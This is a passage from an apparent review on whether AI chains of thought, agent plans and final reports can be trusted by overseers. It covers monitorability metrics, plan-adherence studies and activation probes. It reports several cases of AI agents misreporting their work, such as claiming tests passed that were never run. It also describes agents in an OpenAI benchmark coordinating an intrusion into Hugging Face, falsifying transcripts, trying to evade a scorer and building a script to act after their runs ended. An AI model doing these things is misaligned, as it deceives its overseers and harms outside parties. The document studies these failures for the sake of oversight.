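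On easier tasks, the probe did find some information about the answer right at the start. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret this as a rough impression based on familiar patterns, because the prediction became stable only near the end of the reasoning. They also used such signals to decide when a model could skip the chain of thought. Qwen3-32B could do so on up to 16.2 percent of questions with almost no loss of accuracy, so it did not need the written reasoning to answer them.

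So the chain of thought is part of the decision on tasks that need many dependent steps, and may be partly a justification on tasks that don't. The evidence is limited because the two models were fairly small and a probe can miss information in a form it was not trained to detect. The probe also looked for the final answer, so it could miss cases where an agent settles on a general approach early and leaves the details open. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can do far more without written reasoning than its predecessors, so its chain of thought may be part of the decision on fewer tasks.

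### Tokens that need not mean what they say

All of this assumes that the words in a chain of thought mean roughly what they would mean if a person had written them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that nobody has established this and that much of the evidence is against it. Because developers typically reward only the final answer, a muddled derivation that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a valid one. Nothing in this procedure requires the text to make sense to a reader. Humanlike phrases in the text also prove little. DeepSeek drew attention to R1 writing "aha" in the middle of a problem. When a person says this, something has just changed in her mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no such internal state and that its next pass differs only by one more token in the input.

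Their best evidence comes from an experiment by some of the same researchers. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, the log of a standard search algorithm (A*) solving it, and the route the algorithm found. Each line of the log recorded the algorithm opening or closing a cell, and the number of steps needed to reach that cell. These lines have exact meanings, so the researchers could check a model's logs mechanically, which nobody can do with reasoning written in English.

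The trained models often produced a correct route after an invalid log. The researchers then swapped the logs between mazes, so that each training example paired a maze with the search log from a different one. Models trained on these examples did about as well as those trained on the correct logs, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning made the routes more accurate without making the logs more valid. The length of a log was only weakly related to the difficulty of its maze.

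This seriously undermines the hope that text a model relies on must also be readable. Models trained with logs did much better than models trained on routes alone, and the swapped logs helped about as much as the correct ones. Deleting a log would therefore probably make the route worse, even when a reader can learn nothing about the maze from it. A test that only removes the text can show that a model needs to write something, but not what the text means.

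To find out whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, a researcher has to change the text. In work that Young summarizes, Lanham and colleagues did this with earlier Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. If a researcher changes a model's written count of 3s from three to four and its answer changes from odd to even, the model is using the written number as a number. Lanham and colleagues found that the text's effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

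In the clue experiments, a reader who knows only English and arithmetic could follow the models' text from the clue to the answer, which nobody could do with a log from the wrong maze. The difference may come from how the models learned. The maze models had seen their symbols only in the training logs, so once the researchers scrambled those logs, nothing tied the symbols to the maze. A large language model has already learned words from human writing when reinforcement learning begins, though it can still drift from ordinary usage. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and DeepSeek gave the released version further training partly to stop this.

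Kambhampati and colleagues are right that looking like reasoning is not enough, and that researchers have to check each new model. But they ask whether the text leads to the solution by valid logic, and an overseer often doesn't need that. An overseer can still learn what a model is about to do from bad reasoning, just as a courier's bad argument for taking the bridge shows that the courier will take it. They also exempt an agent's commands to its tools from their criticism, because a command must have a fixed meaning outside the model to work.

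### Measuring what a reader can tell

If the words in a chain of thought carried no ordinary meaning, a monitor that reads them should do no better than one that sees only the model's actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes this comparison with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. It measures monitorability, the ability of a monitor to predict some property of a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability differs from faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text omits a step, but any monitor that can do basic multiplication can follow the calculation.

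The evaluations use three methods. In an intervention test, the researchers change the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the answer. In a process test, they choose a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, they see whether the monitor can detect behavior that they can check independently. For example, they may know from the code that the model cheated on a programming task.

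They score the monitor with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two success rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model does 100 programming tasks and cheats on 40. The monitor flags 32 of those 40 and clears 54 of the 60 honest runs, so its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that cleared every run would be right 60 times out of 100 but would score 0, because it would catch no cheating. One that tossed a coin would score about 0.25.

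Intervention tests need to adjust for answers the model would have given anyway. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 40 of 100 runs without a hint and in 55 of 100 with it. The hint then accounts for about 15 of the 55, or 27 percent. The model would probably have given the other 40 without the hint, and nobody can tell which 15 the hint caused. It would be unfair to penalize a monitor for not flagging all 55, so the metric takes this fraction into account.

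Small effects are also easy to confuse with chance. Guan and colleagues estimated each effect from 30 runs with the intervention and 30 without, and at first kept every question on which the effect looked positive. In one test, the prompt gives the model a reason to underperform on purpose. Late in a reinforcement learning run, the model had largely stopped underperforming on purpose, and many of the remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes that the chain of thought could not be expected to explain. Including them made monitorability appear to fall. The researchers now select questions using some of the runs and compute the score from the others. This method left too few valid questions late in training to report a score.

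In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, so the text is probably at least somewhat informative to a reader. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. Over two large reinforcement learning runs at OpenAI, monitorability rose early in training and then changed little, though two runs are weak evidence about future ones.

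A larger network does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can take place in activations. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining budgets differed by up to a factor of about 100, and compared them at equal capability. Generally, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to the performance of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computation and gives slightly worse results, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The exact size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one model did not fit the trend.

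Developers can also get more text by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint. This helped the monitor, but less so when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new chain of thought behind it.

### Steps, motives and small influences

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was about as easy to monitor as earlier GPT-5 models overall, but harder on medical questions in which the prompt included the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. The model's chain of thought often raised the possibility that the guess was a trap, and did not visibly cite it as evidence. Yet across many runs, including the guess made the model more likely to give that diagnosis as its answer. A monitor who read a single run would reasonably conclude that the guess had played no part, and in some runs that may be true. The monitor could detect this kind of influence only by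 comparing many runs with and without the guess.

GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor from its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. On several tests, the gap largely closed when researchers compared chains of similar length. The gap remained on questions that included a patient's guess. The guess shifted the model's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of it, though Astra's final answers to these questions cited the guess more often than Sol's did.

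A model can easily leave small influences like this one out of its chain of thought, because a patient's guess can change which of two close answers the model chooses without any calculation that it would need to write down. The model can also leave out its motives, because once a preference has determined which plan to pursue, the model can carry out that plan without stating the preference.

For a plan report, the order of operations is therefore usually the most trustworthy part of a trace, provided that the task was hard enough to require writing, and the description of what each operation is for is less trustworthy. In one of OpenAI's tests, the models face programming tasks that they can complete only by getting around a constraint. Sol's reasoning tended to describe the workaround openly as a way to bypass the constraint, while Astra's often described it as ordinary modularization,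 the routine division of code into separate parts. A reader of Astra's trace would know which code it was going to move but would have to work out for herself that moving it defeated the constraint.

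## Whether agents with plan lists and memory files do what they wrote

A model solving a math problem goes directly from its chain of thought to the answer, but an agent that repairs software writes its plan early and may then work for hours, encountering error messages and test results it did not plan for. The software around the model largely determines whether the task list still describes what the agent is doing by then.

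### Three agent designs

A typical task in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household that researchers use to test agents, is to put a heated potato on a kitchen counter. In the simplest design, called ReAct (for "reasoning and acting"), the scaffold calls the model in a loop until the agent finishes or reaches its step limit. At each call, the model writes a short thought and one command, such as going to the fridge. A thought may mention a later step, but the agent keeps no list of later steps.

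Oota and colleagues compare this with a design they call Plan+ReAct. Before the loop starts, the software asks the model for a plan, such as "find a potato, pick it up, take it to the microwave, heat it, put it on the counter." The software then runs the same loop with this list in the model's input at every call. No part of the program compares the model's commands with the list, so the model can still open a drawer that the list doesn't mention or carry a cold potato to the counter.

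In the planning-as-routing design, the software itself reads the plan. The model chooses one of four kinds of plan, and the software passes the task to an executor, a control program written for that kind. The executor for a fixed plan takes the first item, has the model carry it out, and then takes the next. If the task is to heat a potato and put it on a counter, the model decides where to look for the potato, but not whether to heat it before putting it on the counter.

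A report copied from this enforced list always gives the steps in the right order, because the program can't take them in any other order. Under Plan+ReAct, a report copied from the same list is right only if the model follows the list on every call. A ReAct agent has no list to copy, so it has to make up a plan when someone asks for one.

Even an enforced plan doesn't fully determine what the agent will do. The executor for "sequential" plans rewrites the remaining steps after each result, so a report copied from the plan is accurate only until the next revision. The "search" executor carries out several candidate plans separately and keeps the result that a judge rates highest, so nobody can know in advance which plan it will choose. The "hierarchical" executor splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers in a set order, but it can run out of steps. On ALFWorld, hierarchical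 plans averaged 10 to 13 items, and agents reached the end of them on only 30 to 41 percent of tasks, compared with 54 to 73 percent for fixed plans. Someone reading one of these plans could rely on the order of the steps, but not on the agent reaching the last one.

An agent can also faithfully carry out a bad plan. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, therefore score plan adherence (whether the actions follow the plan) separately from plan quality (whether the plan suits the goal). A report based on the plan is accurate if the agent follows the plan, even a bad one. Accurate reports of bad plans are especially useful because they give someone a chance to object. But adherence can be measured only when the plan is visible. Jia and colleagues tested their scoring on three sets of agent runs. They left out the plan scores for two sets, one from a coding agent and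 one from a commercial data-analysis agent, because the recorded text contained no high-level plan.

### How often agents kept to a plan they could ignore

Oota and colleagues ran all three designs with three language models on four benchmarks. Besides ALFWorld, they used Mind2Web and WebArena, which consist of website tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from open-source software. For the Plan+ReAct runs, a rule-based checker tried to match each step of the plan to something the agent did. A run passed only if every step the checker could score appeared in the planned order. Extra actions between steps did not count against it.

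| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract reports that 22 to 45 percent of runs kept the declared structure on three of the benchmarks. Eight of the nine figures in the table's first three rows fit that range, but Gemma's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified is well below it. The abstract leaves out WebArena, which is the exception. The paper's text reports higher rates for WebArena (66 to 69 percent) and shorter plans than its table does, so the exact figures for that benchmark are in doubt.

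Agents kept to short plans much more often than to long ones. On ALFWorld, the three models kept to between 37 and 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this decline would occur even if every step were equally likely to be carried out. An agent with an 85 percent chance of carrying out each step in its place would complete a four-step plan as written about 52 percent of the time and an eight-step plan about 27 percent. DeepSeek-V4's decline from 37 percent on plans of four or five steps to 21 percent on plans of six or seven is about what a constant chance per step would produce. Gemma's rate fell from 50 to 5 percent between the same two groups, whereas a constant chance per step would have lowered it only to about 36 percent. Models may also write longer plans for harder tasks, where more goes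 wrong.

The test behind these percentages is strict in one respect, since an agent that skips one of six steps fails even though its plan correctly predicted the other five. The percentages also depend on a judgment that people find difficult. Two people independently checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement with each other was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The checker's agreement with each of them was 0.31 and 0.34. For example, an agent may heat the potato after a long detour and first put it down on the wrong counter, and reasonable readers will disagree about whether it followed the plan.

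The plans also made little difference to whether the agents succeeded. With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, the success rate was 0.44 with no plan and 0.48 with a plan in view. With Qwen3.6 it was 0.535 and 0.540, and on SWE-bench Verified DeepSeek-V4 did slightly worse with a plan. If adding a plan barely changes the result, an agent that stopped writing plans, or wrote something else in their place, would succeed about as often.

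Enforcing the plan changed the results far more. In the paper's headline result, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 0.48 to 0.92. This overstates the benefit of following a plan, because the search executor used there gets several attempts at each task. The hierarchical executor reached 0.84 without running several candidate plans. Both figures come from using one kind of plan for every task. When the model chose the kind of plan itself, the rate was 0.72. On SWE-bench Verified, the best executor raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 0.36 to 0.44. The gain varies a lot between tasks, but it gives developers some reason, besides wanting accurate reports, to build agents that execute their plans as written.

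### The workflow beneath the plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues studied what determines an agent's actions when it departs from its plan. They changed the plan while keeping the task the same. They used SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing reported bugs whose standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code (navigate), write a test that shows the bug (reproduce), edit the code (patch), and test the edit (validate). The scaffold's developers wrote this plan, so the study measures how well agents follow a plan they are given. Agents might treat plans they write themselves differently.

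The 21,120 runs covered eight settings. In three of them, agents received the standard plan, the standard plan repeated every five steps, or no plan. In the other five, they received a modified plan that left out the reproduction phase, left out validation, added runs of the project's existing tests, added a closing summary, or put patching before reproduction.

To score each run, Liu and colleagues reduced it to a sequence of phases and calculated three fractions:

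coverage = planned phases that occurred / planned phases

order = longest set of phases that first occurred in the planned order / planned phases

fidelity = planned phases / all phases that were planned or occurred

Compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

For example, one agent wrote a test before it looked at the code, then navigated, patched and validated. Its coverage and fidelity are 1, and its order score is 3/4 because three of the four phases came in the planned order, which gives a compliance of about 0.91. Another agent navigated, patched and submitted without any tests. Its coverage and order scores are 1/2 and its fidelity is 1, which gives a compliance of 0.63. An agent can therefore skip half the plan and still get a score that looks fairly good. The phases are easy to recognize. When two of the researchers labeled 320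 actions by hand, their agreement with each other and with the automatic labels was 0.99.

Without a plan, each model still followed its own workflow. Agents running Devstral-small, a model specialized in coding, mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order. GPT-5 mini mostly did the same but often skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 largely went from navigating to patching. The prompt didn't supply these workflows, so they must have come from training.

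The agent's actions depend on an amortized policy as well as the written plan. The model was trained on very many bug fixes, and its parameters map a situation (a bug report, an open file, a failed test) to the kind of action that tended to come next. When the plan and this learned workflow agree, the agent's actions match the plan perfectly, and a reader can't tell which of the two produced them. A reader can distinguish their effects only when they conflict, and experiments on habits in people and animals use similar logic. Devstral-small tended to write its test before patching even when the plan told it to patch first. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests, which the standard plan never mentions, and both continued to reproduce bugs after the researchers had deleted that phase from the plan.

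Still, the plan had some effect on the models' behavior. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase than with no plan at all. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, and the drop was largest for the DeepSeek models, which had followed it less closely than the others. A plan can apparently help a model that doesn't carry out its steps, perhaps by keeping the model focused on the repair. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models and compliance for DeepSeek-V3.

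These results differ from those of Oota and colleagues, who found that plans had a small effect. The difference may arise because SWE-agent's plan contains advice from experienced developers, whereas the agents in their experiments received only what the same model had just written. Some of the DeepSeek-R1 results also reflect broken runs. When the plan lacked the reproduction phase, the model produced badly formatted commands in 349 runs, many of which ended early. Liu and colleagues also suspect that some models had seen solutions to these bugs in training. On 31 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with less risk of this, average compliance was 13 percent lower.

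An agent's record on similar tasks may therefore be as informative as its plan about what it will do. Even if Devstral-small's plan puts patching first, the agent is more likely to write a test first.

### Plans and final reports in real sessions

Benchmarks give agents a fixed task and no one to talk to, whereas Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. A session can leave three records: the plan the agent wrote, the scaffold's log of the agent's actions, and the agent's final message telling the developer what it had done.

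Many of the plans were themselves plan reports. Most came from messages telling the developer what the agent would do, such as read a configuration file and then run the tests. Others came from task lists that the agent kept with a special tool. When both were present, they overlapped little. Task lists tended to cover the whole request in broad steps, while the messages covered the next few steps in detail. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled the two kinds, so their results don't describe either one separately.

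To compare the records, they assigned every planned step, logged action and reported action to one of six types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (run a command or test), NETWORK (fetch something from elsewhere), ORCHESTRATE (manage task lists and helper agents) and OTHER. They then measured how far the log departed from the plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the sequence of planned steps, |P| is its length, and L is the log. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Take this case:

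P = READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, NETWORK

L = READ, READ, WRITE, EXECUTE

The longest common subsequence is READ, WRITE, EXECUTE. Its length is 3, so the divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The whole score comes from the missing NETWORK step, because the measure ignores extra actions such as the second READ. Order also affects the score. If the log were WRITE, EXECUTE, READ, the longest common subsequence would be WRITE, EXECUTE, and the divergence would be 0.5.

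Average divergence was 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, and the agents abandoned 27.7 percent of planned steps on average. Both figures are rough. The measure counts a planned edit as done if the agent edited any file at the right point, and a typical log had 59 actions for six planned steps, so many matches were probably chance. This makes the agents look more faithful to their plans than they were. The language model that extracted the plans made them look less faithful, because it included steps the agents never stated. In a hand check of 171 extracted steps, 33 did not appear in the agent's text.

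Developers were no more likely to change or remove the agent's code afterward when the agent had diverged a lot from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95 percent interval 0.74 to 1.35), so leaving the plan did not mean doing worse work. This fits Agre and Chapman's view of a plan as one resource among others, which a sensible agent may drop when the code differs from what it expected. The finding also means that a developer who sees only good results gets no warning that the announced plans are unreliable.

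The final messages referred to an average of 9.4 percent of the logged actions, largely because the messages were short. The median message made four claims, and the scoring matched each claim to at most one action, so a message with four claims about 59 actions could score no higher than 7 percent. In a related test, a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the final message alone and scored 0.20 out of 1. A message that correctly listed six of 59 actions would score about 0.18 on the same measure. These results show that the messages leave out nearly all of the process, but they can't show whether the omissions misled anyone.

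Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether a final message resembles the plan more than the log. For a reported sequence R, they calculated

drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

In the example above, suppose the agent reports that it edited a file and fetched some data (WRITE, NETWORK). The plan contains both steps in that order and the log contains only one, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The median drift over all sessions was zero, but drift rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). The agents' messages resembled the plan more than what they had done in the sessions where they had departed furthest from it. Such messages would make it look as if the agents had carried out their original plans.

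Part of this pattern follows from the formulas, however. When divergence is zero, the log contains the entire plan in order, so it must contain at least as much of the final message as the plan does. Drift can therefore be positive only when the agent has departed from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich show that the relationship remains when they control for the lengths of the three sequences, but this doesn't remove the constraint. The agents may well drift toward their plans, though probably less strongly than the correlation suggests.

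The study also did not establish how often the final messages were false. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, but one of the researchers' hand checks showed that it found support too often. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged 67 percent to be supported, while hand coding found support for 36 percent. Their agreement was 0.185 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's overall count. The 36 percent is not an estimate of the true rate either, because they deliberately drew the sample from different categories of verdict.

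One agent wrote that all tests passed, but its log showed only searches through the test files and no test run. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository when it had only checked their status. Each message described the result the developer wanted, but the log lacked the command that would have produced or confirmed it. A developer could have caught either error by checking the log for that command.

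The study covers only coding agents, and about 83 percent of the sessions used one product, Claude Code. The divergence and drift results exclude sessions in which the agent never stated a plan, and those sessions may differ from the rest.

### How long a plan keeps its influence

One possible reason why agents leave their plans is that the text stops mattering to the model as other text piles up after it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tried to observe this inside the network. They asked an agent in ALFWorld for a step-by-step plan near the start of each task and let it continue. Then they replayed the same sequence of actions and observations to the model with the request and the plan cut out. Before each action, they compared the model's internal activations in the two versions:

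contrast = 1 − cos(h_with, h_without)

Here h_with and h_without are the vectors of activations at the last token before the model responds, and cos measures how closely their directions match. A contrast of 0 means their directions are identical, so keeping the plan made no difference by this measure.

With Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks, the average contrast was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. With Llama-3.1-8B on 20 tasks, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. Mehta and Datta warn, with good reason, against concluding from these drops that the model retained almost nothing of its plan after a single action.

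The version without the plan still contained everything the agent had written afterward, so a first thought such as "as planned, I'll take the potato to the microwave" would restore part of the plan. The two versions differed in length and in the position of every later word, which changes the activations regardless of the plan's content. A plan can also affect the agent's early actions, and once the agent has taken them, its situation can be enough to predict most of the remaining actions without the plan.

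In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the contrast instead grew over the course of the task, to about 0.13. This result comes from 15 tasks with longer runs, so it can't be fairly compared with the Llama result, but it shows that a plan's influence does not always fade. Reasoning models often restate parts of their plan as they go, which makes the effect of the original text especially hard to isolate.

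A separate experiment tested what happens when the scaffold actually deletes old text. On long tasks, an agent's history eventually exceeds what the model can take in, and the scaffold then drops or summarizes the oldest part. With the full history, the Llama agent succeeded in 56.7 percent of 150 runs. When the scaffold kept only the agent's basic instructions and the four latest messages, success fell to 22.0 percent. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7 percent, and adding occasional reminders of it gave 24.7 percent. Mehta and Datta no longer had the results for individual tasks, so they could not calculate how much of these small differences was due to chance. Still, the plan clearly did not make up for the missing history. An agent with a list of five steps also needs to remember which cupboards it has searched and whether it already has the potato.

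A plan stored in a memory file remains on disk after the scaffold has dropped it from the model's input. An overseer can therefore find a clear, detailed plan that the model no longer reads. Before copying it into a report, she would need to check when the scaffold last showed it to the model and whether the model's recent actions still follow it.

### What the writings of the Hugging Face attackers revealed

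In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated what the agents had been trying to do. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files.

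The agents' chains of thought and messages explained behavior that would otherwise have been baffling. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. Instead they spent days on elaborate schemes to replace the target programs, falsify their own records and find out how the scoring worked. They did this because they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer.

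The messages also showed how the agents divided up the work. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments, more than 15 percent of which concerned tampering with transcripts. These messages were plan reports from one agent to another. The investigators could also read the agents' chains of thought, which showed whether an agent meant to do what it had agreed to. An agent called 49903 proposed a tripwire, a script that would send information about the scorer to the other agents after its own run had ended. It built the script but deleted it minutes before submitting, after reasoning that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit. Another agent promised to sacrifice its run for an experiment, later tried to delay by two hours, and apparently gave in after a third agent pressed it to keep its word.

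To study motives, the investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other runs, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60 percent and solutions or records for roughly 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they believe the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want old records to learn about the scorer.

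Many agents had no definite plan for the attack. They hoped to find something useful on Hugging Face's servers and share it, without a clear idea of how it would help them pass. An honest report of their plans would have given little beyond the next step. But the agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, and concluded, "We should continue."

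The investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because many were millions of tokens long. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They found frequent reasoning about evading automated security checks, but only rare and weak signs of a wish to deceive people. They also searched for agents trying to manipulate their own chains of thought and found none. How reassuring this is depends on how good the search was and how much of the agents' reasoning appeared in the text.

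Even the record of actions was not fully reliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could treat the log as the one account that the agent did not write. Here, agents had falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, so the record showed one command or result when something else had happened. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, but more careful falsifications would have been harder to detect. Many agents aimed to use this technique to fake a legitimate capture of the flag, though the investigators did not have time to look for a clear statement of how. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, probably because an outside process had shut them down, so nobody knows what they would have submitted.

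## What can be read from a policy that acts without writing a plan

The delivery robot with the trained network keeps no route in a file, but it may still have a plan. Its network may have learned only which way to turn at each junction, in which case nothing in its activations at the depot represents the bridge. Or the network may work out a route in its activations before the robot leaves, then choose turns that follow it. If the robot has no plan, an overseer can still predict where it will go, but there is no intention for her to find. If it has a latent plan, she could in principle read it while the robot is still at the depot. As the example of Pengi showed, orderly behavior doesn't settle whether the robot has a plan, so researchers have to examine the activations.

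### Decoding a future action

The usual tool is a probe, like the ones that Xu, Yu and colleagues used to look for early decisions in a chain of thought. Suppose engineers record the robot's activations at the depot, g, for 3,000 trips, and note afterward whether each trip went over the bridge, through the market or round the ring road. A linear probe has a list of weights w for each route k and computes

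score(k) = w_k · g

The probe predicts the route with the highest score, and training adjusts its weights until the predictions match the recorded routes. If the probe then correctly predicts the route on 95 percent of new trips before the robot moves, the activations at the depot contain information about the route.

That information need not be a plan. The robot's input includes the address, and if every address north of the river requires the bridge, the probe, rather than the network, may be working out the route from the address. Engineers can check this by training a second probe on the raw input and comparing the two. But even information that the network has added may not affect its choices. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the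 task requires no planning.

Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing it and watching what happens. They can set some activations to zero (ablation), add the probe's weights for a different route (steering), or copy in activations from a run on a different input (activation patching). If the engineers add the market weights at the depot and the robot then drives through the market, the representation helps determine the route. They also need to try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might send the robot somewhere else.

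### Look-ahead in a chess network

By 2024, Ruoss and colleagues had shown that neural networks could play chess at close to grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. Such a network might rely on a vast number of rules about patterns on the board, or it might look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for internal look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with a search program, but they used only the network, which chooses a move from a position in a single pass.

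In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network, Leela, receives only the starting position. If it looks ahead, its activations should represent the rook's move, and its choice of the knight's move should depend on them. Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time, replacing its activations with those from a slightly altered position. In one of the later layers, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in this puzzle) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The most important of the other squares had an average effect of only 0.55, excluding the square that differed in the altered position and the square where the first move lands. A probe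 could predict the third move with 92 percent accuracy.

To make look-ahead likely, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to look ahead, but not how often Leela does so. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the finding to the fifth and seventh moves, and the seventh appears to be near the network's limit.

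In a later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the same Leela network can look ahead to a winning line and then play something else. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 such positions and repeated the earlier tests on them. They could still decode the moves of the winning line, and interfering with those moves still lowered the probability of the correct first move. But 87.3 percent of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When they steered the network away from its tendency toward safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

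An overseer who decoded the winning line in one of these positions would have predicted a sacrifice that the network never made. The line also passes a causal test, since it affects how likely the network is to play the correct move. Activations can represent a candidate course of action, so an overseer also needs to know whether the network has selected it.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a network that plays the game well after model-free training, without a built-in model of the game. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that a network can learn to plan even with model-free training.

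The researchers began by guessing what a planner would need to represent. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". They took the correct answers from recordings of complete games. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board.

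When the decoded answers were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when a route turned out to be blocked, the arrows sometimes shifted to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a game, its decoded plan came to match its later moves more closely over those steps, as one would expect if the agent was still planning.

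To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route after this change.

| Change to the activations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
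|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely across sets of random weights, but the probe weights clearly did better. The researchers renewed the "never" signal at every step, so they held a changed plan in place rather than giving the agent a new plan once and letting it continue.

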